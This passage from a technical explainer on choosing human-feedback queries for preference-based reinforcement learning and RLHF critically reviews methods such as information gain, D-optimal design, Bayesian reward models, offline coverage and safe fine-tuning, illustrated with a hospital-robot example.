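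- Prediction entropy is $H(\bar p)$, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction.
- Disagreement is the variance of the models' picks, where a model picks the first clip if its $p_m$ is above 0.5.
- Expected information gain is $H(\bar p)$ minus the average of the $H(p_m)$.

The program scores every pair in the pool and requests feedback on the highest-scoring pair. The information gain subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which model was right. Here is how the scores compare for four pairs.

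| Predictions of the models | Prediction entropy | Disagreement | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.49, half 0.51 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.0003 bits |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.53 bits |
| All 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0 |

The first row might be two clips in which the hospital robot waits equally politely for a trolley. Every model predicts that the evaluator is equally likely to choose either clip, so the answer is uncertain but gives no evidence about which model is right.

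In the third row, the average is also 0.5, but the answer favours one half of the models over the other by nine to one. Each model still assigns a probability of 0.1 to its less likely answer, which is an uncertainty of $H(0.1)$, or 0.47 bits. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits.

The first three pairs have the same entropy. The second and third also have the same disagreement score, although the second is nearly useless. Only information gain picks out the third pair.

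### Choosing a whole batch

Evaluators usually answer queries in batches, and the 20 pairs with the highest scores may be nearly identical. Suppose the program asks twice about the pair in the third row. After the first answer, one half of the models is nine times as credible as the other, so the second answer provides only 0.21 bits of information, even if the evaluator judges the pair afresh.

One remedy is to select for diversity directly. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes DUO, a method that chooses pairs that are informative, different from one another and close to what the current policy does. Novelty-based sampling, which favours behaviour unlike anything people have already labelled, has a similar aim.

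Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, accounts for overlap automatically. It is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Larian and colleagues' experiments. With $\phi(\tau)$ for the total features of a trajectory $\tau$, comparing $\tau$ with $\tau'$ gives information about the weights only along the direction $x = \phi(\tau) - \phi(\tau')$. The design matrix adds up the directions covered so far:

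$$V = \lambda I + \sum x x^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. A D-optimal design is the set of comparisons that makes the determinant of $V$ as large as possible. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of weights that are still plausible.

Suppose the robot's features are the number of steps in the forbidden corridor and the number of near misses with people, and $\lambda = 1$. Comparing two clips that differ by two forbidden steps raises the determinant from 1 to 5. A second comparison of the same kind would raise it to 9, but comparing clips that differ by one near miss would raise it to 10. The program therefore chooses the near-miss comparison, even though its clips differ less. The determinant doesn't depend on the answers, so the program can plan the whole batch before anyone has answered.

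### Random rewards as a way to explore

The agent can only show trajectories that its policies produce. Ideally the program would search for the two policies whose comparison would be most informative, but that search is computationally intractable in reinforcement learning. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces this search with random draws. Its algorithm keeps a best estimate of the reward weights and a Gaussian distribution centred on that estimate, which is wide in the directions that past comparisons have covered poorly.

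1. Draw reward weights at random from the distribution.
2. Train a policy on the reward with those weights, using any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Run this policy and a reference policy, which was trained on the best estimate, and store the two trajectories as a candidate pair.
4. Repeat until judging all the stored pairs would multiply the determinant of the design matrix by more than a set factor, $1+C$.
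5. Select stored pairs one at a time, always taking the pair that raises the determinant most. The same pair may come up more than once. Stop when the determinant reaches the value that judging every stored pair once would give.
6. Put the selected pairs to the evaluators, in parallel if there are several people, then refit the weights with the Bradley-Terry formula and start again.

If past answers don't settle how valuable a corridor is, some draws will give it a high reward, and the robot will go there and produce clips of it. Step 5 then removes the pairs that add little.

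Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound on $R(T)$, the regret summed over $T$ rounds, where each round counts the average regret of its two policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(T) \le O\left(\sqrt{(1+C)\,\kappa\, d^3\, T \log(dT/\delta)^3}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The constant $\kappa$ is large if some comparisons are nearly certain. For example, it is about 101 if the predicted probability can reach 0.99. Apart from the logarithm, the total grows as $\sqrt{T}$, so it takes about four times as many rounds to halve the average regret per round. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

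The theorem doesn't guarantee any saving in queries. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, an algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to $T$ to keep its regret on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. But they also tested the algorithm on cart-pole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Over ten runs with simulated answers, the version with experimental design had the highest return and used far fewer queries than the versions without it.

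Step 2 could be dangerous outside a simulator. A random draw can give a hazard a positive reward, and the robot then trains to seek it out. The regret bound limits the total loss of return, but it doesn't limit the number of violations. A simpler version of the algorithm is even riskier, because it centres its draws on zero and ignores the current estimate. Its regret during training can grow in proportion to $T$, although the shortfall of its final policy is guaranteed to shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

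### Tracking uncertainty in a neural network

Uncertainty is harder to track in a neural network than in a weighted sum. For a reward model with 5,000 weights, a full covariance matrix has 25 million entries. Two recent methods keep a Bayesian distribution over a small part of the network.

Zhou and Biyik first train the network briefly on eight answered queries and record how its weights move. They find the 200 main directions of this movement and restrict later changes to these directions, which reduces the covariance matrix to 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the distribution without retraining on the old answers. The program then draws 100 reward models from the distribution and uses them to calculate the expected information gain of each pair in the pool.

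The paper compared this method with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 12 seeds each. It scored each method on how well its reward model predicted held-out answers over the course of the 60 queries. A run with this method took 12 minutes, about a fifth of the time an ensemble needed, while the slowest method took 13 hours.

Choosing queries by information gain instead of at random raised this score by 0.12 for the ensemble but by only 0.01 for the new method, an increase too small to rule out chance (p = 0.077). Even with random queries, the new method scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones, so it mostly saves queries by learning more from each answer.

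However, the better reward models didn't lead to better policies. Policies trained on the reward models from all five methods had similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. The answers also came from a simulated evaluator with a single set of preferences. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted those labels well.

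In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) apply a similar idea to language models. They train the reward model as usual, then use a Laplace approximation, which calculates how sharply the loss curves around the final weights of the last layer. The flatter the curve around a weight, the wider the range of values that would fit the answers.

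For each prompt, the language model writes several candidate responses. The program draws a reward model from the distribution and selects the response that this reward model scores highest. It pairs this response with either another strong response or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. A setting $\alpha$ controls the mix of these two criteria.

With 1,400 comparisons, the resulting reward model agreed with the evaluator on 59.7% of test pairs at the best setting, against 56.1% when the program compared two random responses. Each figure averages three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, each from a single run. The random method did worse with 3,500 comparisons than the Bayesian method did with 1,400, which suggests that the Bayesian method needs less than half as many queries.

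But that result calls for caution. Random guessing would score 50%, and on 500 test prompts an accuracy near 60% has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and another reward model stood in for people. Cercola and colleagues measured the accuracy of the reward model but not the quality of the policy.

### Where random choice does as well

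Erskine and colleagues tested prediction entropy on small grid games. The agent learned from the game's own reward and from four simulated trainers, who judged single actions right or wrong and were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The trainers judged random actions from recent play in one version and the actions with the highest entropy in the other.

On Taxi, a game about driving passengers around a grid, the two versions did about equally well, with areas under the learning curve of 209.19 and 209.75. They were also close on an easy map of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, with areas of 38.30 for random choice and 38.59 for entropy. On the most constrained map, where the agent had to pass through particular gaps, entropy did better, with an area of 26.40 compared with 19.12 for random choice.

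Erskine and colleagues suggest that an open map offers many good routes, so several actions in the same place are about equally good. Entropy is high there because the choice doesn't matter, as in the row of the table where every model predicts 0.5. On a constrained map, high entropy is more likely to mean that the decision determines whether the agent succeeds.

Entropy also helped on a medical task with little room for error, giving insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Over all of training, an adult patient's blood glucose was in the healthy range 88.6% of the time with entropy and 80.4% with random queries. For an adolescent the figures were 75.6% and 69.6%, and for a child 54.4% and 49.5%. Because they cover all of training, these figures reflect how much harm happens while the agent learns.

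A second reason for failure is a poor estimate of uncertainty. Among other methods, Zhou and Biyik tested dropout, which gets different predictions from a single network by switching off random parts of it. With dropout, choosing by information gain scored 0.02 lower than random choice, a difference within the noise. The measure used to choose queries also matters. The two methods that predicted answers best did no better than random choice when they used prediction entropy or disagreement instead of information gain. Cercola and colleagues note that when Christiano and colleagues chose queries by disagreement within an ensemble, results on some tasks got worse. Ye and Benton compared ways to pick examples for a grader's prompt and found no clear winner.

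*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) presents a method that decides for each pair of responses whether to ask a human about it. In the theoretical version of the algorithm, the number of queries stays below roughly $d^2/\Delta^2$ however long training lasts, where $d$ is the dimension of the feature space and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response and any worse one. This avoids the worst case that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues mention, but only by assuming that near-ties don't occur.

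The practical version builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities imply a reward for each response. If the two rewards are close, the program asks the evaluator. If they are far apart, it skips the query and trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The published formula has the inequality the other way round, but the query counts, which rise with the threshold, fit this version.)

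Ji and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and averaged its scores on six standard benchmarks.

| Training | Queries | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary method, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Ordinary method, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Selected pairs only | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| Selected pairs plus pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |

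The full method scored higher than ordinary training on all the pairs, with about half the queries. But stopping ordinary training early saved almost as many queries and lowered the score by only 0.06 points. Selection without pseudo-labels scored slightly lower than stopping early, so the improvement came from the pseudo-labels. The improvement also depended on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five, the full method averaged about 0.3 points lower than ordinary training on all the pairs.

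Pseudo-labels are a safety risk because no person labels the pairs the model is confident about. If the model is confidently wrong about a hazard, it will keep training on its own mistake.

### Pairs that people can tell apart

The scores above are also correct only if the evaluator can see the difference between the clips. If people give the wrong answer 20% of the time, the best pair in the first table scores 0.17 bits instead of 0.53. Active selection can make such errors more common, because the reward models are often uncertain about clips that look alike or in which little happens.

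*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs of segments of a robot arm's behaviour by how easy they should be to compare. It starts with random pairs and filters them twice.

The first filter measures movement. For each segment, the program estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster. A high density means the arm stayed in one place, so the program keeps the 30% of pairs with the lowest total density.

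The second filter compares directions. Principal component analysis finds the line along which each segment varies most. The program takes the dot product of unit vectors along the two lines, which is the cosine of the angle between them, and keeps the pairs with the lowest values. A weakness of the published formula is that two arms moving along the same line could score either +1 or −1, depending on the software, because a line has no forward direction. A value near 0 would be better evidence that the directions differ.

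SENIOR also encourages the arm to explore by giving it a bonus for reaching positions that are common in the preference data but rare in its recent experience. In six simulated tasks, such as opening a door, Ni and colleagues added both parts to an existing method and raised its average success rate from 54% to 97%. On a door-lock task, the combination succeeded nearly every time with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Each part helped on its own, but the two together did best.

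The experiment doesn't test whether people find the pairs easier to compare. A script gave the answers by comparing the true rewards, which works equally well for any pair. The selection rule must have helped in some other way, probably by leaving out clips in which the arm did nothing relevant to the task. Accurate answers do matter, though, because success fell sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong.

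Filtering clips for movement could also hide some hazards. For example, a hospital robot that parks in front of a fire door barely moves, so evaluators would rarely see clips of it.

### Producing behaviour worth asking about

All the selection rules can only choose among things the agent has already done, a limit that SENIOR's bonus addresses. Language models have the same problem, because if a good response is very unlikely under the current policy, the model may never write it, and people can't choose a response they are never shown.

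Several methods try to fix this with an exploration bonus, which raises the reward of responses that the model has rarely tried. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that a common form of the bonus doesn't work. Language-model training normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before preference training. The common bonus favours reward models under which the best policy, after this penalty, scores highly. Because the penalty holds that policy close to the reference model, the bonus mostly raises the reward of responses that are already common. With the most widely used penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it has no effect on the final policy at all. (The published methods still explored to some extent, because their code used approximations that departed from the theory.)

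Li and colleagues replace this with a bonus that grows as the policy gives less probability to the reference model's responses. They apply it only to responses that lost a comparison, so that it doesn't make preferred ones less likely. The gains on general prompts were modest. With one model, the win rate against the untrained version, as judged by a reward model, rose from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0%, depending on the form of the bonus.

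The gains were larger where exploration should matter most. A mathematics experiment used only training problems that the starting model could not solve in two attempts. On three sets of test problems, the share solved within 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to about 62%. A program checked the answers, so this result doesn't depend on a reward model's scores.

A language model can explore by writing unusual text, which evaluators can read before anyone acts on it. But to explore, a robot has to carry out unfamiliar behaviour, unless it first asks for permission.

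### Starting from related tasks

The designer can also start with a pretrained reward model instead of choosing queries more cleverly. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), Hejna and Sadigh pretrained a reward model on preference data from earlier tasks using meta-learning. Ordinary pretraining optimises the weights for the earlier tasks, while meta-learning optimises them so that a few training steps on a few answers produce a good model for a new task.

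On simulated manipulation tasks, this reduced the number of queries by a factor of 20. That was enough for them to train policies on answers from real people, and they also demonstrated the method on a real robot arm. The same reduction would cut the 5 hours of answers that Christiano and colleagues needed for some Atari games to 15 minutes.

The saving depends on the new task resembling the old ones. If none of the earlier tasks involved a person on crutches, pretraining won't help the reward model score behaviour around one, and a handful of new queries may not include such a case.

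### When to stop asking

The designer also has to decide when to stop asking. A better measure for this than information gain is how much return the robot could still lose because of what remains unknown. Information gain is a poor guide because an answer can reveal a lot about the reward without changing what the robot should do.

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that fit all the answers so far. The maximum regret of a policy $\pi$ is its largest possible shortfall over this set:

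$$MR(\pi) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\Bigl(\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\Bigr).$$

The designer chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, called the minimax regret, and stops asking once this value is small enough to accept.

In the earlier example of the robot's two routes, suppose each forbidden step subtracts $w$ points, where $w$ is somewhere between 0 and 1. The shortcut has a return of $9 - 6w$ and the detour $7 - w$. If $w$ is 1, the shortcut scores 3 points less than the detour. If $w$ is 0, the detour scores 2 points less than the shortcut. If the robot has to commit to one route, it should take the detour, which has a maximum regret of 2 rather than 3.

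The two routes are equally good at $w = 0.4$, so the best question is whether the penalty for a forbidden step should be more than 0.4 points. If so, the detour is best for every remaining value of $w$; if not, the shortcut is. Either way, the maximum regret falls to zero and the program can stop asking questions. A program that maximised information would keep asking questions to narrow the range of $w$. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, each further answer could provide a full bit of information without ever changing the robot's route.

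Regan and Boutilier set out this approach in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). A person answers queries about whether a particular reward is above or below some value, and the program chooses the queries that should reduce regret. Their method found near-optimal policies while leaving much of the reward function unspecified.

The method is harder to use with neural networks and fallible people. One wrong answer can remove the true reward function from $\mathcal{R}$, and a bad policy may then have a calculated regret of zero. A program could avoid this by sampling reward models from a Bayesian distribution, such as Zhou and Biyik's, but it would have to train a policy for each sample to find the best possible return.

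The test takes less computation for a safety limit, because it requires no further training. The designer can draw many cost models that fit the answers, run the current policy, and check whether its expected cost stays below the threshold under nearly all of them. If the policy fails, the designer can use the cost models under which it exceeds the threshold to choose which behaviour to ask about next.

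## Asking all the questions once

In a one-shot scheme, the agent first explores its environment without feedback. A program then picks a batch of questions that covers what a good policy might do, people answer them all, and the policy trains on their answers. The scheme works well if the trained policy keeps to behaviour the batch covered, but can fail badly otherwise.

### Exploring before anyone answers

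Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove a guarantee for a version of this in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, REGIME, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

1. Explore without any reward until the program can predict accurately where actions lead.
2. Use these predictions to find the two policies whose expected features differ most in a direction that the batch doesn't yet cover. Add the pair to the plan and repeat.
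3. Run every planned pair and record one trajectory from each policy.
4. Ask people to compare the two trajectories in every pair.
5. Fit the weights to the answers and compute the best policy for those weights.

The first three steps use no answers at all. Step 2 picks the pair with the largest value of

$$u(x) = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x},$$

where $x$ is the difference between the two policies' expected features and $V$ is the design matrix from the previous section. Adding $x$ to the batch multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1 + u(x)^2$, so this is the D-optimal rule again, applied to policies instead of stored clips.

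The same formula measures the uncertainty in the fitted reward for a new trajectory. If $x$ is the difference in features between the new trajectory and a reference trajectory, then with high probability the error in their predicted difference in reward is at most a constant times $u(x)$.

Suppose the hospital robot's features are again forbidden steps and near misses, with $\lambda = 1$. People compare 24 pairs of clips that differ by one forbidden step and contain no near misses, so $V$ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal. Here is the uncertainty about two new trajectories, each compared with a trip that has no forbidden steps or near misses.

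| Batch | Trajectory with 2 forbidden steps | Trajectory with 2 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 24 comparisons on forbidden steps | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 48 comparisons on forbidden steps | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| 12 comparisons on each feature | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Doubling the first batch doesn't help with near misses. Even the figure of 2.00 comes from $\lambda$, which is effectively an assumption that the weights aren't huge, rather than from human feedback.

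### How many answers the theory requires

Ignoring logarithms and factors such as episode length, Zhan and colleagues prove that about $\kappa^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$ answers are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. This bound doesn't include the number of states. An earlier algorithm, which asked for an answer on every pair of trajectories it collected, had a bound of $(|S|^2|A|d + \kappa^2 d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 features and $\kappa = 101$, the earlier bound is about 40 times larger. REGIME still has to collect the trajectories, but people don't have to watch most of them, because learning how the environment behaves doesn't require human judgments.

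The constant $\kappa$ can be very large. If the rewards of two trajectories can differ by up to $r$ points, $\kappa = 2 + e^r + e^{-r}$, which is about 22,000 for $r = 10$. People pick the better clip almost every time whether it is 8 or 10 points better, so it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from their answers. Zhan and colleagues therefore also analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state, which people judge assuming the agent acts perfectly afterwards. If one bad action lowers the total reward by at most 2 points, $\kappa$ falls to about 9.5. But the evaluator then has to imagine the best continuation of each action, which is much harder than watching two clips.

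REGIME is also more useful as a proof of how few answers could be enough than as a practical algorithm, because step 2 requires an intractable search. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replaced this search with random draws.

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2022) uses a simpler question, which is whether an action is good or bad in a given state. The agent first explores with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, then chooses its queries from the state-action pairs it recorded. At each step, it considers all the answer models that nearly agree on the pairs chosen so far, and adds the pair on which two of them disagree most. Choosing queries this way requires no answers either, so the agent can send the whole batch at once.

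The number of queries is on the order of $H D^2/\Delta^2$, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $D$ measures how complicated the pattern of human answers can be (roughly the number of features, for a linear model), and $\Delta$ is the evaluator's margin over guessing. An evaluator who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3, and one who is right 55% of the time has a margin of 0.05 and needs 36 times as many queries.

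This number depends on the target accuracy $\varepsilon$ only through logarithmic terms. Each action is either good or bad, so once the estimated probability of the answer "good" is within $\Delta$ of the truth, rounding it gives the right label. Zhan and colleagues' method has to estimate continuous weights instead, so it needs four times as many answers to halve $\varepsilon$.

Exploring first can be enough because the exploration reaches every region that any policy, including the one trained later, could visit often enough to matter. If the candidate reward functions are simple enough, one that is right on all the recorded points will also be right almost everywhere else. The argument fails if exploration missed a region, or if people judge by something that none of the candidate functions can represent.

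In a small simulation, Kong and Yang's method needed about 70 queries to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 without active selection. Getting within 0.01 took about 150 queries and 2,000 environment steps. Accuracy did depend on the number of queries here, because the theorem gives the number needed to get every label right, and a policy can be fairly good before that.

Outside a simulator, the robot would go down the corridor by the operating theatres many times while exploring without feedback, because nobody has yet told it to avoid that corridor.

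### What a single batch saves

Asking all the questions in one batch saves waiting time. At 4 seconds each, 5,500 answers take one person about six hours, but twenty people could finish them in under twenty minutes. If the same queries came in ten rounds with an hour of training between them, somebody would have to be available all day. Zhan and colleagues point out that a single batch also lets engineers adjust and rerun the later steps without calling the experts back. They note that feedback is often collected in nearly this way already. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, most of the labelling didn't depend on the training that followed.

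The recorded behaviour can also be reused, because the program chose it without using any particular reward. A second hospital with different rules could relabel the same clips, provided the same features matter there.

A fixed batch of questions is also easier to audit. A safety officer can go through the list before anyone answers and check that it covers trolleys, fire doors and people on crutches. In an iterative scheme, the full list doesn't exist until training is over, and it differs from one random seed to the next.

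For safety, the largest benefit is probably that a policy can train entirely on records, without acting in the world. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving company that can't redeploy a possibly unsafe controller to collect better data, so it has to learn from logs of human driving. The intermediate policies then never break a safety limit on a real road. But using existing records doesn't remove the need for exploration and, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues put it, only shifts the problem to data collection.

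### When the policy leaves the batch

Learning from a fixed dataset is called offline reinforcement learning. Its main requirement is coverage, usually measured by the concentrability coefficient $C^*$. This is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the best policy spends 20% of its steps in a lift that makes up 0.1% of the data, $C^*$ is at least 200.

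*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a finite $C^*$ is necessary and sufficient. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to $C^*$. If the best policy does something the data never contains, $C^*$ is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

When feedback comes as comparisons, the data must also cover differences between the features of paired trajectories, in addition to states and actions (*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, 2026). If every clip contained exactly one near miss, the near misses would cancel out in every comparison and their weight would stay unknown.

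Many analyses of preference learning required the data to cover whole trajectories, which is a much stronger condition. Suppose the best policy chooses each of 30 actions 1.2 times as often as the data does, and the steps don't affect one another. The ratio for the whole trajectory is then $1.2^{30}$, or about 237. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends only on the ratio for single states and actions. It also finds that learning may become intractable when the feedback is a nonlinear function of the whole trajectory. An example is a single "unsafe" label for a segment with at least one bad step.

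When coverage fails, training makes the problem worse because it pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose the robot trains on the first batch in the table, which contained no near misses. It correctly learns that a forbidden step subtracts 0.5 points, but its fitted weight for near misses is zero, when each one should subtract 2 points. The detour therefore scores 6.5, as in the first section. A new route through a crowded waiting room takes 20 steps with three near misses, and the reward model scores it at 8 when its true value is 2.

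A cost model trained on the same clips would probably miss the danger too, since nobody labelled a near miss as unsafe. The Lagrangian method from the first section wouldn't help, because it raises the penalty only when the cost model predicts a violation.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, provide some evidence of how much using learned models can worsen results. They ran an offline algorithm, CDT, once with the true rewards and costs and once with models of them learned from 10,000 labelled pairs of segments. They also tested their own method, PreSa, which trains the policy directly on comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels without fitting a reward or cost model. A script generated all the feedback. The table gives average normalised scores for representative tasks in three simulators, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

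| Simulator | CDT, true functions: return / cost | CDT, learned models: return / cost | PreSa: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 0.52 / 1.24 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.22 / 0.78 |
| Bullet Gym | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.28 / 0.29 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.34 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 1.28 | 0.27 / 0.44 |

The learned models raised the average cost in all three simulators and pushed it over the limit in two where CDT had stayed within the limit. Gong and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate over long episodes. The experiment doesn't show how many of these errors came from poor coverage and how many from ordinary fitting error. PreSa stayed within the limit on average but had lower returns, especially in Bullet Gym.

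In a test with human labels on two driving tasks, people judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 63% for CDT with learned models. The test used only ten trajectories per method and three seeds.

Gong and colleagues prove that PreSa's safety score on the dataset is close to its expected score. They conclude that a policy that looks safe on the data will stay safe when deployed, but this doesn't follow, because the theorem applies to new segments from the same distribution as the dataset. A deployed policy produces its own segments, which may look quite different.

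### Pessimism about unfamiliar behaviour

A standard remedy is to assume the worst about anything the batch didn't cover. The program subtracts a constant (here 1) times the uncertainty $u(x)$ from each predicted return. The waiting-room route has an uncertainty of 3, so its score falls from 8 to 5. The detour has an uncertainty of only 0.2 and ends up with a score of 6.3, so the robot takes the detour. For a cost model, the program adds the uncertainty instead.

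Reward uncertainty is hard to calculate for a large language model. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) say that ignoring it is a major weakness of the standard method, and present an alternative that never computes it. When the data is fixed, their training objective favours reward models that predict little improvement over a chosen baseline policy. In practice this adds a term that pulls the trained policy toward the baseline.

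Pessimism keeps the policy away from unfamiliar behaviour, but it can't reveal whether any of that behaviour is good. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what any method can learn from comparisons that all come from the starting policy. In the worst case, the number of answers needed grows with $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the policy's parameters and $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target. $C$ can grow exponentially with the distance between the two.

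### Making an existing policy safer from fixed records

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that does its task well but breaks the safety limit. It fine-tunes the policy on 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones, without further interaction with the environment. The unsafe set is deliberately small because such data is hard to collect in settings like driving.

PREFINE adapts direct preference optimisation, which needs a better and a worse action in the same state. Two recorded trajectories rarely pass through the same state, so PREFINE draws the second action from the current policy. It treats the recorded action as better than the policy's if the trajectory was safe, and as worse if it was unsafe. Some of these labels are wrong, because an unsafe trajectory can contain good steps, so a second term in the loss rewards the policy for imitating the safe, high-return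 trajectories. Without this term, return fell sharply within 10,000 training steps.

Verma and colleagues compared PREFINE with four other methods on 12 simulated tasks. Here are the averages over the tasks, where a normalised cost below 1 is within the limit.

| Method | Return | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Imitating the safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
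| Preference learning without the imitation term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE, which matches the distribution of safe behaviour | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| CPQ, which penalises unsafe actions as if they were unfamiliar | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

PREFINE had the highest return and the lowest cost of the five safety methods. Its cost was 94% lower than the original policy's, and its return was 26% lower. Verma and colleagues describe the method as keeping expert-level performance. Its return stayed at 0.93 on one task, a four-legged runner, but fell from 0.95 to 0.41 on BallRun. Some loss of return is unavoidable on tasks that both reward speed and limit it.

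PREFINE's advantage over plain imitation came entirely from the seven Safety Gym tasks. On the five Bullet Gym tasks, imitating the 100 safe trajectories did about as well, with an average return of 0.64 and a cost of 0.59, compared with 0.63 and 0.56 for PREFINE. Both methods exceeded the cost limit on the same task, CarCircle.

The records were also unusually good. The benchmark's designers collected them by training many policies under different safety limits, and the states in the safe and unsafe sets overlapped by roughly 70%. Verma and colleagues say their conclusions assume the data covers the states the policy visits reasonably well. The safety labels came from the benchmark's true costs, so the experiment doesn't show how PREFINE would perform if people made mistakes in labeling.

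### When one batch is enough

One batch of questions can be enough if the agent can safely explore everything the trained policy might do, which usually requires a good simulator. The designer also needs to know which features matter, and the batch has to contain pairs that differ in each of them. People's answers should be clearly better than guessing, but the comparisons shouldn't be so one-sided that everyone gives the same answer. If the batch comes from existing records, it should at least cover a policy good enough to use, and training should be pessimistic about everything else.

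The designer can test coverage after training by running the policy in a simulator and calculating $u(x)$ for its trajectories. In the example, the waiting-room route would stand out with a value of 3, compared with 0.2 for the detour. The designer would naturally then ask people about that route, which adds a second round of questions. Kim and colleagues' design for the first batch does not depend on the starting policy's coverage, but their guarantee still requires two rounds.

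This test can't detect a feature that nobody listed. If the robot's features don't include people on crutches, a trip that cuts in front of someone on crutches has the same $x$ as a trip down an empty corridor, so the calculated uncertainty is the same for both.

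## Asking in rounds while the agent trains

When a test shows that the hospital robot has learned to go through the waiting room, the designer can ask people about that route and train again. An iterative scheme does this routinely, so each batch of questions covers behaviour that the policy has just learned. The resulting policies usually have higher returns than those trained on the first batch alone, but they were usually trained on more answers too. The loop can also fail in ways that a single batch can't.

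### The loop and its settings

Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its behaviour.
2. Choose queries from the recordings and put them to the evaluators.
3. Fit the reward model to the answers.
4. Train the policy on the reward model's predictions.

The next round starts at step 1 with the new policy. The designer has to decide how many rounds to run, how many queries to ask in each, what to do with old answers, and whether to start each round's training from the latest policy or the original.

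At one extreme, the program could retrain the policy after every answer. That takes too much compute for a language model, so *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) considers very large batches and few policy updates.

In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, the agent practised, people answered queries and the reward model trained all at the same time, rather than in separate rounds. On the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start, and the query rate then fell as training went on. On the Atari games, the rate fell to half its starting value after 5 million frames and to about a tenth by the end of training, at 50 million. The early answers keep the policy from learning the wrong behaviour at the start, and the later ones cover states that the agent has only just reached.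 On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that those about new behaviour would carry enough weight.

### How fresh answers counter over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens because every reward model overrates some behaviour, and a policy trained to maximise predicted reward tends to learn that behaviour.

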